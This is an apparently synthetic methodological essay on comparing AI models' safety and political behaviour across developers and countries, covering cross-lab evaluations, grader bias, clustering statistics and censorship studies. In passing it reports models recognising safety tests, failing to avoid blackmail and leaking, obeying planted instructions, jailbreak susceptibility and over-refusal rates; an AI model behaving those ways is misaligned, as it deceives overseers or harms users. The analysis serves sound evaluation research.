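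One test measured whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user pushes against them. People hired to find weaknesses had developed the test conversations while working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed their messages to Claude. Both Claude models did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks targeted its own models.

The bias could also favor the developer's own models. If a developer uses a test during training, its newer models may have learned to pass that test in particular. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, so a developer's own test may give its models an advantage or a disadvantage.

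The choice of what to count also affects which developer looks better. On questions meant to provoke false statements, without web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. Claude would look better in a count of errors, though o3 might look better in a count of useful answers. OpenAI reported both figures, as an evaluator with a stake should.

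#### A grader that expects one style of refusal

Grading caused the clearest distortion. On a set of jailbreaks, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap arose because its automatic grader misgraded Claude's answers more often than the other models'.

In one example, a landlord who despises babies, old people and disabled people asks what other reason to give when turning them away. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader counted this as a success. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful grounds for choosing tenants, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader counted this as a failure. Even without favouritism, a grader that judges blunt refusals more accurately than tactful ones will penalise whichever developer trains its models to be tactful.

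#### What the results suggest about self-interest

When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models, neither simply reported that its own were better. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. A finding that two rivals reach with separate tests deserves more trust than one that a single company reports about its competitor.

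OpenAI and Anthropic chose to evaluate each other's systems, and each knew the other would publish too, which gave both a reason to be fair. A developer that tests a rival without being tested in return has less to lose by being unfair. A rival can also withdraw access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month of publication, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

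### Limiting the evaluator's influence

Evaluators can fix the tests before they see any results, as CAISI did with its benchmark suite. For behaviour studies, they should also fix the settings, the grader and how they will handle technical failures. Caciolai and colleagues were right to move Kimi K2.6 to other software, but an evaluator with a stake could make such a change for a model it favours and not for a rival's. A rule such as "change the software for any model that scores below 5%, and report both scores" removes most of that freedom.

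Mutual evaluation would be more informative if it were fully crossed, with each developer running its own tests on both companies' models under settings both approved. If each company's models did better on its own tests than on its rival's, that would show a home advantage, as the two sets of translations could have done for Gemma. The tests would need to be about equally hard, or at least share a scale.

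Outside evaluators have less reason to favour one company, but they may have other interests, as a government body does when it compares domestic and foreign products. They also depend on developers for early access. AISI tested three Anthropic models, including a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, for sabotage of AI research and found none, though the models could partly recognise the safety scenarios as tests. Because the study covered only one company's models, it can't be used to rank developers.

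A cheaper option is an outside review of a company's own assessment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be very low in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and published an independent review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, alongside it. Reviewers can challenge the reasoning, but they are still responding to a case the company built. Shared tools also let a rival rerun a published audit and see whether the result holds. Anthropic, for example, has released Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents create test situations for other models.

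Releasing transcripts may be the most useful remedy, because it lets critics regrade the answers without paying to run the models again. Martorell and colleagues plan to publish their requests, their code and the grader's verdict on every response, but only 60 of the responses. Anyone who suspects the DeepSeek grader is too lenient would have to query the models again, and by then some may no longer be available. However, transcripts can contain harmful material, and releasing them all may put them in the training data of later models. Evaluators who can't publish everything could still give the complete set to a few outside researchers, including some chosen by the developers whose models did badly.

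## How many developers a panel needs

Even with a perfect grader, researchers can learn a lot about each model but very little about developers. PowerBench has 495,936 responses, but they come from 24 models, 16 developers and two countries. The relevant sample size depends on whether a claim is about one model, models in general, developers or countries.

| Level | Number in PowerBench | Claim that depends on it |
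|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 768 basic requests | How often a particular model refuses requests like these |
| Models | 24 | How current models tend to react to a change in the request |
| Developers | 7 US, 9 Chinese | Whether the two countries' developers make models that behave differently |
| Countries | 2 | Which features of a country lead to the difference |

Martorell and colleagues found that all 24 models refused requests to take power from someone more often than requests to weaken someone without benefiting the user. They made that comparison within each model, repeating it 24 times, so it hardly matters who built the models. To compare countries, they had to compare different models. Models from one developer may share its habits, so a second model from OpenAI adds less evidence about American developers than a first model from another American developer.

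When a claim compares two named companies, such as that Anthropic's models refuse more than OpenAI's, the sample is each company's models, and similarities among one company's models are part of the finding. But models from only two companies can't show how large developers differ from small ones, however many models are tested.

### More prompts or more developers

Suppose models' true refusal rates average 14% and vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each developer supplies one model. A country's average then has two sources of error, the choice of models and the choice of prompts:

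variance of the average = (variance between models + variance per answer / prompts per model) / number of models

More prompts shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more models shrink everything.

| Models per country | Prompts per model | Margin of error on the gap between countries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 11.4 points |
| 12 | 100 | 8.5 points |
| 12 | 1,000 | 8.0 points |
| 12 | 10,000 | 8.0 points |
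| 24 | 100 | 6.0 points |

With 12 models per country, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 gains half a point. Doubling the number of developers gains five times as much and requires far fewer answers.

Medical researchers face a similar choice between more patients per hospital and more hospitals. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding clusters, such as hospitals, generally reduced prediction error more than adding the same number of observations to ten existing clusters.

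Repeated answers from one model add even less. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against treating them like answers from different people, because this makes margins of error too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests repeating a test until the margin of error is small enough, for instance 0.2 on a five-point scale. This is a good rule for describing one model, but it gives no information about other developers' models.

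### The clustering formula

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much information a sample loses when its members come in similar groups:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and m is the average number of models per developer. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike two models from the same developer are than two from different developers in that country. It is 0 if sharing a developer makes no difference and 1 if a developer's models all behave identically.

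*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts, since test writers often produce many versions of one template. It discusses a published test in which a model answered each of 328 prompts five times. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,640 answers would provide about as much information as 547 independent ones.

When developers contribute unequal numbers of models, m has to be a size-weighted mean, calculated by squaring each developer's number of models, adding the squares and dividing by the total number of models. In PowerBench, OpenAI has three models, three other US developers have two each and three have one each. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba has three models, Moonshot has two and seven others have one each.

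- US: m = (9 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 12 = 2.0
- China: m = (9 + 4 + 7 × 1) / 12 = 1.67

If we assume ρ = 0.6, the 12 US models are equivalent to 12 / (1 + 1.0 × 0.6) = 7.5 independent models, and the 12 Chinese models are equivalent to 12 / (1 + 0.67 × 0.6) = 8.6.

Martorell and colleagues' main statistical models include random effects for prompt and model, but not developer. A random effect for model gives each model its own baseline refusal rate, so hundreds of answers from one model don't count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about its country. Without a random effect for developer, the analysis assumes that OpenAI's three models are no more alike than any three American models.

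If ρ is 0.6, the standard error of the gap between countries should be about 22% larger. Basing the test on 16 developers instead of 24 models would then raise the gap's p-value from 0.067 to roughly 0.16. The gap wasn't significant to begin with, but it was significantly larger on power-shifting requests than on control requests (p = 0.017). If models from the same developer are as similar in this respect, that p-value would rise to about 0.07.

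#### How alike one developer's models are

The 0.6 is an assumption, and ρ probably differs between behaviours. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) gives some basis for guessing its value. Bosnjakovic tested 18 models from six developers on 18 measures, such as flattery and overconfidence. On most measures, the spread between developers' averages was similar to the spread among one developer's models, with ratios from 0.84 to 2.09.

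With about three models per developer, some of the spread between developers' averages is due to chance. Subtracting that part gives a ρ of (0.84² − 1/3) / (0.84² − 1/3 + 1) = 0.27 at the low end and, by the same calculation, 0.80 at the high end. These figures are rough, and the models weren't matched on capability, which may account for part of the resemblance between models from the same developer. In PowerBench, a ρ of 0.27 would make each set of 12 models equivalent to nine or ten independent ones, and 0.80 would make it equivalent to seven or eight.

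A single ρ also ignores differences in how closely each developer's models resemble one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared the written reasoning of 25 models. Anthropic's models formed a tight cluster, while each OpenAI model was closer to the centre of another developer's cluster than to OpenAI's own. When Anthropic was excluded, models were no closer to others from their own developer than to models from other developers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measured overlap in the wording of models' explanations, also found the greatest similarity within Anthropic (0.614) and much less within xAI (0.414). A third Claude model may therefore add less new information than a third GPT model, at least about style.

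Models from different developers aren't fully independent. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its choice of optional tools more closely than any other model tested did, including Anthropic's other models. For that behavior, Kimi and Claude are doubtful as separate evidence about the habits of Chinese and American models.

#### Spending a fixed number of models

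With ρ at 0.6, the same 12 models can be worth anything from 12 independent ones to fewer than two.

| Developers | Models from each | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.6 |

Models from one developer are never worth more than 1/ρ independent models, here 1.67, however many there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar ceiling for grader models. The nine graders' mistakes overlapped so much that together they were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and adding more similar graders could not have raised that above about 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 graders were worth only about two. The same arithmetic applies to refusal rates, but these figures don't carry over because they describe shared mistakes on particular questions.

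A researcher should therefore usually add a new developer before adding another model from one already in the panel. The panel should still include two or three models from some developers, because estimating ρ requires them and a wider choice makes it easier to match on capability.

Matching can also remove developers from a panel. Keeping only PowerBench's rank pairs whose two models are within 4 points of each other removes Amazon and MiniMax altogether. Leaving out Kimi K3 instead of MiniMax-M3 keeps all nine Chinese developers, since Moonshot has another model on the panel.

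### One system per country

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the smallest possible panel, with one system per country for each task. They gave the systems eight tasks on which psychologists have found differences between Americans and East Asians, such as how much detail people put into a landscape. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 handled text and interpreted pictures, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 drew pictures. Based on a power analysis, the researchers collected 100 runs for each combination of country and prompt language, or 400 per task.

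DALL-E 3's landscapes contained an average of 11.5 objects, and iRAG-1.0's contained 8.1 (p < 0.001). This is strong evidence that the two systems draw differently, but as evidence about countries, the 200 pictures from each system have an effective sample size of 200 / (1 + 199 × 1) = 1. The power analysis used the number of runs, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Hu and colleagues divide each gap by the spread of the runs, which mostly reflects how much a system's own answers vary. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm, positive emotions, ERNIE gave the maximum rating in every run, so its spread was zero. If ERNIE were compared with another system that never varied, even a tiny gap between them would have an infinite effect size.

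Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's origin doesn't predict whether it follows the human cultural pattern. One pair of systems can't establish this, because another pair might have followed the pattern. The researchers say they use significance only to describe differences between sets of outputs, which is reasonable, but they generalize beyond those outputs when they refer to "US models".

### What small panels can show

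Slightly larger panels can still mislead. Wang and colleagues saw a trade-off between two safety measures with seven models, but it vanished with 18. A quarter of their random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, which is about the rate expected by chance if the measures are unrelated and the models are independent. With 18 models, the chance of a correlation that large falls to about one in 28.

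Even the 18-model correlation, +0.02, depends on which developers are included. Leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39. Wang and colleagues also estimate that 18 models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is at least 0.62.

A test that compares two countries without making assumptions about the spread of refusal rates needs at least four developers per country to reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every Chinese developer's models refuse more than every American developer's. With three developers per country, there are 20 ways to split the six into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest refusal rates in one group and the three lowest in the other. A split this clean would therefore arise by chance 10% of the time. With four per country, the figure is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

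*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* covers models from four US developers and two Chinese ones, so it can't pass that test for a difference between countries. Its main finding, that all seven models were more likely to assume Chinese institutions when asked in Chinese than in English, doesn't depend on such a difference. Even with only six developers, all would lean the same way just 3% of the time if language had no effect.

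Most real differences are less clear-cut, and detecting them takes more developers. The table shows how many independent developers each country needs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| True gap, in standard deviations between developers | Developers needed per country |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 64 |

With the equivalent of about eight independent models per country, PowerBench could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which is 15 percentage points in the invented example.

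### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

PowerBench's odds ratio of 2.3 between Chinese and US models has a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.7, judging by its p-value, so the data are compatible with almost no difference and with a very large one. Allowing for developers as above widens the interval to roughly 0.7 to 7.7. Martorell and colleagues rightly say only that they detected no effect. Wang and colleagues describe one of their own null results as "not evidence of none".

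A researcher who wants to show that two groups behave alike can use an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the difference.
3. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%. The procedure requires evidence for a claim of equality, so a small or noisy study can no longer support that claim just by failing to find a difference.

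This test also requires many developers. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about 23 independent developers per country for the interval to fit inside ±5 points, even if the measured gap is exactly zero. With eight per country, a study could at best show equivalence within about 9 points. A wider margin makes the test easier to pass, so researchers need to give a reason for their choice that readers can judge.

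### Analysing the developers a study has

#### Developer random effects

The most direct correction is to add developers to the statistical model:

log-odds of refusal = baseline + country + developer + model + prompt

The developer term lets all of OpenAI's models share a tendency to refuse more or less than other American models. The uncertainty about the country term then reflects how much developers vary.

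Estimating the variation between developers well takes several developers with more than one model each. Ten of PowerBench's 16 developers have only one, so only the other six would provide evidence of how alike a developer's models are. With so few, the software may estimate the developer variation as zero, which would be weak evidence that developers don't matter but would make the country result look as certain as before.

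#### Resampling whole developers

Another method is to draw developers at random with replacement, include every model from each developer drawn, and recalculate the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which developers happened to be on the panel.

Wang and colleagues measured the link between refusing harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks. After adjustment for capability, the correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with p = 0.0005 when treating the models as independent. Resampling the eight developers gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97, so the link probably exists but could be weak. The interval would include zero if two further models, which had no usable agent results, were both very safe.

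Resampling developers works poorly when there are very few of them, because too few different samples are possible. The study of institutional frameworks resampled models instead, which treats Alibaba's two Qwen models as unrelated. But resampling its two Chinese developers would have given only three possible combinations: Alibaba twice, DeepSeek twice, or one of each.

#### Leaving one developer out

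Repeating the analysis with each developer left out in turn takes little work and is easy to understand. Researchers can also leave out single models. In Bosnjakovic's study, Meta ranked last of five developers on both emotional flattery and false balance, which means treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one. Without the small Llama 3.1 8B, Meta ranked third on both. Llama 3.3 70B did better on false balance than every Anthropic model, so Meta's last place on that measure mostly reflects which Llama models were on the panel.

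A result that holds no matter which developer is dropped may still be wrong, because the developers on the panel may all differ from those left off it. The range of results usually understates the uncertainty and is not a margin of error.

#### Preregistration

Researchers can also publish a dated plan before collecting data. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that testing language models is so cheap that researchers can easily try many prompts and settings, which makes false positives more likely. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* includes a template for such plans. For a comparison of developers, the plan should specify the models, whether the analysis counts models or developers, and what margin would count as equivalence.

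A preregistration's date needs to be verifiable. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but their notes had no independent timestamps, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore call all their analyses exploratory. Even with a verified date, preregistration does not make up for sampling only two developers.

### Why two countries can't give a general law

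People who say that Chinese developers make more cautious models usually mean next year's models and new companies as well. For that claim, today's developers are a small sample. If the claim is only about current products, it's fine to treat the gap between PowerBench's developers as a fact, not an estimate from a sample, because they include many of the main developers in each country. Bosnjakovic takes a similar view, treating the 18 models as the companies' actual line-ups and generalising only to similar test questions, not to untested models.

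Claims about what kind of country produces cautious models are even harder to support, because the sample is only two countries. China and the United States differ in language, regulation, access to chips and much else, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their models. Testing more developers from these two countries measures the gap more precisely but doesn't increase the number of countries compared.

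A large study of American and Chinese models might show that the Chinese ones refuse more, but it couldn't show that strict regulation makes models refuse more. Testing that would require several countries with strict rules and several without, preferably with a few developers in each.

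## What a remaining difference says about a developer or a country

Suppose a gap between two developers' models persists after a researcher has matched them on capability, tried a second grader and counted developers instead of answers. People may still draw three different conclusions from it:

1. The developer's models behave differently. This needs a fair test of enough of its models, and the claim should be no wider than the test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for instance, may differ on only a few HarmBench requests.
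2. The developer's training choices caused the difference. This needs a comparison in which one choice changes and almost everything else stays the same.
3. The developer intended the difference, or the law required it. This needs evidence about people and institutions, such as training guidelines, internal messages or a regulator's orders.

CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models, which supports the first conclusion for those models. The count doesn't show whether the narratives came from ordinary web text or from DeepSeek's post-training, or whether anyone at the company wanted the models to repeat them.

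### What remains after adjusting for capability

Wang and colleagues looked for differences between developers that capability doesn't explain. They ranked models by safety, removed the part of the ranking that exam scores predicted, and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. The analysis covered 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each.

Their measure, ε² (epsilon squared), is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because, with 33 models in seven groups, about 19% of the variation would lie between the groups on average even if the developer made no difference. After the correction, ε² is around 0 in that case and close to 1 if the developer accounts for nearly all the variation.

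| Outcome | ε² | Range when leaving out one developer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.69 |

These effects are large, and no single developer produces them. Anthropic's models were nearly perfect on both tests, but the figures are still 0.27 and 0.54 without them. Among three models with similar exam scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

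The developer's country would be a poor summary of these results. Mistral Large, a French model, had the lowest jailbreak score of all 41 models, 0.09 out of 1. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.37.

Wang and colleagues say that their findings are not causal. Their exams measure knowledge, so the developers' models may still differ in agent skill. Each developer also has only three to eight models. The results support the conclusion that these developers' models differ at similar exam scores, but they don't show which training choices caused the difference.

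### How to read a mixed result

Martorell and colleagues report seemingly conflicting results on developer country. Chinese models had higher odds of refusing power-shifting requests (odds ratio 2.32, p = 0.067), but the difference was not significant, either overall or for any single type of request. Yet the gap between the countries was significantly larger on these requests than on control requests, by a factor of 1.93 (p = 0.017).

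The difference between two gaps is clearer than the gap itself because some models refuse many requests of every kind, which adds noise to a plain comparison of countries. Most of that noise cancels out when researchers compare each model's refusals of power-shifting requests with its own refusals of control requests.

Together, the two figures imply that Chinese models had only about 1.2 times the odds of refusing a control request. They may therefore be more cautious about power in particular rather than in general. But the evidence is weak, because the p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for the many other tests in the study or for the similarity of models from one developer. The result also depends on the choice of controls, which included dark fiction and explanations of how scams work.

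Chinese models may be more reluctant to help people gain power, but this needs a new test. It would go too far to conclude either that there is no difference between countries or that Chinese models refuse more. The new test could check which kinds of requests show the widest gap. If China's rules on social stability cause the gap, it should be larger for requests aimed at a government or a whole society than for requests aimed at a colleague.

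The study also found no sign that models favor their developer's country. When a request would take power from one country's people and give it to another's, the odds of refusal were 16% lower if the US would lose power than if it would gain it. Martorell and colleagues detected no difference in this pattern between US and Chinese models. With so few developers, they could easily have missed a small difference, but a strong home bias would probably have shown up.

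### Political content

The gaps between countries are much larger when the questions are about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 such questions, 100 times each. Many were about protests, dissidents and other topics that China is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

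Thirty of the questions covered less sensitive topics, on which Baidu's censored search engine returns information. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these. If Chinese models refused more because they were weaker or more cautious in general, the gap should have been about the same on both sets of questions. The control requests in PowerBench serve the same purpose, but the contrast here is far clearer. But less sensitive topics, such as top leaders, are also better documented, so some refusals to discuss an obscure dissident could come from a lack of knowledge.

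A model can also withhold information without refusing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. The researchers looked for answers that advance the Chinese government's account of a subject, for example by calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". The Chinese models did this 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as the other two, depending on the grader.

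The language of the prompt mattered about as much as the model's origin. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, and did so in every model, including Meta's Llama and Mistral's Pixtral. The language result is more reliable than the origin result because it compares each model with itself. The origin result depends on only two non-Chinese models, and the two graders, both American, disagreed about its size by a factor of two, though human experts confirmed its direction.

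In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the developer's region and with the language of the prompt, and the two patterns looked very similar.

They also found that US models differed from one another on progressive values, and that Chinese models differed according to whether their developers aimed them at foreign or domestic users. The paper's title is therefore broader than its evidence. The study shows that ratings vary with who made a model, the first of the three conclusions, but it can't show that the models absorbed their creators' own views.

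### Language can look like origin

A study that tests Chinese models in Chinese and US models in English mixes the effect of language with the effect of the model's origin. In Yang and colleagues' data, the two acted roughly independently, so their effects multiply. A gap of 1.6 to 3.2 times between developers would grow to roughly five to ten times if each group answered only in its home language.

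Buyl and colleagues make this kind of comparison to show how far apart the two countries' models can be. It gives a reasonable picture of what users in Beijing and Boston might see, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the developers.

The same problem affects the most striking figures in *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026), a study of nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. The study measured how often models describe such a people as belonging to a single nation. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of its English answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 62.6% of its Chinese answers, so the two figures differ in both model and language.

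Language can produce what looks like a national bias, even in questions about everyday administration. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* put 60 topics such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage" to seven models without naming a country. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses assumed US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese responses assumed Chinese rules. All seven models showed this pattern, whichever country they came from. If the researchers had tested each model only in its developer's main language, they might have concluded that US chatbots assume US law and Chinese chatbots assume Chinese law.

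### Whether capability could explain the gaps

Only two of these studies dealt with capability directly.

| Study | How it handled capability | Could capability explain the main gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Adjusted for exam scores | Partly, if developers differ in agent skill |
| Martorell and colleagues | Measured it, and the two groups' averages turned out to be similar | Unlikely |
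| Pan and Xu | No matching | Unlikely for refusals, possible for some errors |
| Yang and colleagues | Used only small models | Unlikely for the language effect, possible for part of the origin gap |
| Buyl and colleagues | No matching, but checked answers against Wikipedia | Possible for some regions |
| Sun and colleagues | Asked about the relevant facts directly | Not through missing knowledge alone |

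Low capability doesn't seem to explain the refusal gap Pan and Xu found on questions about Chinese politics. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both developed outside China, were much less capable than DeepSeek's 2025 model, yet they hardly ever refused.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. That could be censorship, or a weak model making something up. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time. It was the newest of the four Chinese models and almost certainly the most capable, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for its errors.

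In Buyl and colleagues' study, the Arab countries stood out more than any other region. Their models had 9 billion and 30 billion parameters, while the largest US model had 405 billion. The researchers checked that each description matched the person's Wikipedia summary, which guards against a model confusing one politician with another. But small models might still write more formulaic descriptions or rate them less consistently.

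For each open question, Sun and colleagues also asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact in a separate conversation, a check that other studies could add with little extra effort. Models often confirmed that a people had ties across the border but left those ties out of a longer account. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a correct answer is imperfect evidence that it knows the fact, but this check still tests the relevant knowledge more directly than a general capability score does.

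### Why origin is a bundle

Equally capable models from different developers or countries still differ in many ways at once. Buyl and colleagues mention training data, the languages a model has to support, and local rules on what it may say. YandexGPT, for example, officially supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up an unusually large part of its training data. Developers also choose how to post-train their models and what filters and instructions to add to their products.

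China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They also make companies responsible for the lawfulness of their training data and for the answers their models give. A law can therefore affect a model's answers through the training data, post-training or a filter on the finished product. Adjusting for post-training would remove some of the law's effect, just as adjusting for capability can remove some of a developer's effect.

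Parts of the bundle can also have opposite effects. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten US models two surveys of moral values and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

The researchers compared each model's answers with each person's on the World Values Survey, which asks how justifiable acts such as divorce are, and scored their similarity from −1 to 1. The models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 larger for US models (about 0.315) than for Chinese ones (about 0.285). On the other survey, a questionnaire about moral intuitions, the researchers detected no effect of the developer's country in their main comparison. They found a very small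 one when they also included runs in which they told the models to answer as someone from China or the US.

The second survey is harder to interpret because even the average Chinese response was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But the models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than that average did. Unexpectedly, Chinese models also rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than US models did.

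Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes. One may be that about half of the text on the web is in English. Another may be that developers in both countries use similar post-training methods, which often aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless. The emphasis on harmlessness may matter because the models and the Americans both gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese people gave these only about average ratings.

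#### Training on rivals' outputs

Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and users have seen DeepSeek's model call itself GPT-4. Haslett and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way might pick up the other model's values along with its skills.

If so, part of a Chinese model's behaviour would have an American origin. Comparing the two countries would understate how differently their developers' models might behave if each company worked independently. The panel would also have fewer independent developers than it appears to.

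Similarity is weak evidence of distillation, though. Two developers can buy similar training material or copy the same published method. Chatbots' answers are also common on the web, so a model could learn to call itself GPT-4 from ordinary web pages. Records of large-scale querying would be stronger evidence, as would a shared set of rare errors that the public data doesn't contain.

Distillation also doesn't explain where the first model's values came from. It moves the question back to the rival's data and post-training.

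### Designs that separate the causes

To show that one part of the bundle causes a difference, researchers need to change that part and hold the others constant. Outsiders can rarely retrain a leading model, but they can approximate this experiment in several ways with open-weight models.

#### A base model against its post-trained version

Some developers publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model they made from it. The two share their architecture and most of their training data, so a difference between them should come from post-training.

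An early attempt, *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), gave political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most chat models came out left of centre and the base models didn't. The main difficulty was that the base models answered too incoherently for the comparison to be conclusive.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, got around part of this problem by reading the probabilities that models gave to the answers A and B, instead of waiting for a coherent reply. They tested seven pairs of models, each from a different developer, in the following way:

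1. Describe a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft.
2. Ask which country acted more justifiably, and separately which acted less justifiably.
3. Swap the order of the countries and average the results, so that a habit of answering "A" cancels out.
4. Keep only the scenarios where preferences usually reversed when the question did.
5. Express the preference as log-odds, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour China.

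| Developer's model | Change from base to chat model | Chat model's final position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | +3.06 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | +1.36 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.25 | −0.72 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral at −0.15, while its chat model gave China odds of about 18 to 1. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, all moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven developers' models therefore moved towards the developer's side, and Yi was the exception.

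The Qwen result is strong evidence that post-training changed how the model answers these questions. The effect extended to invented countries, where memories of real events can't explain it. Qwen's chat model favoured one with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and was hardest on one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland.

The general pattern is less certain. A split at least as lopsided as six to one, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight, though a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training. "The developer's side" here means for or against China, which isn't the same as favouring the developer's own country. In English, for example, the chat model from Mistral, a French company, came out clearly against France.

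The size of the effect also depends on how researchers prompt the model. When Qwen's chat model explained its reasoning before choosing, its preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Its final choices then favoured China barely more often than the other country, so a user who read only those choices would hardly notice the bias.

Base models may also have preferences that this test can't detect. Mistral's base model put almost no probability on either A or B, so its score means little. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might partly reveal a preference that was already there.

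Earlier training matters too. *State media control influences large language models* reports an experiment in which researchers continued the text-prediction training of an open-weight model on Chinese state-coordinated media. The model's answers about China's leaders and political institutions became more positive. The researchers changed the data themselves, so the experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between existing US and Chinese models comes from it.

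The two findings are compatible. State media can influence a model's answers, and post-training can add to that influence or hide it. The title of Bladon and Bent's paper contrasts humans with data, but post-training also uses data, which may include another model's answers.

#### One base, several developers

A second approach compares different companies' post-trained versions of the same open-weight base model. If the versions behave differently, the original training text can't be the reason.

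With two base models and two sets of post-training, researchers can measure both parts. Here is an invented example, showing how often each combination obeys planted instructions:

| | A's post-training | B's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 10% | 22% |
| B's base model | 14% | 26% |

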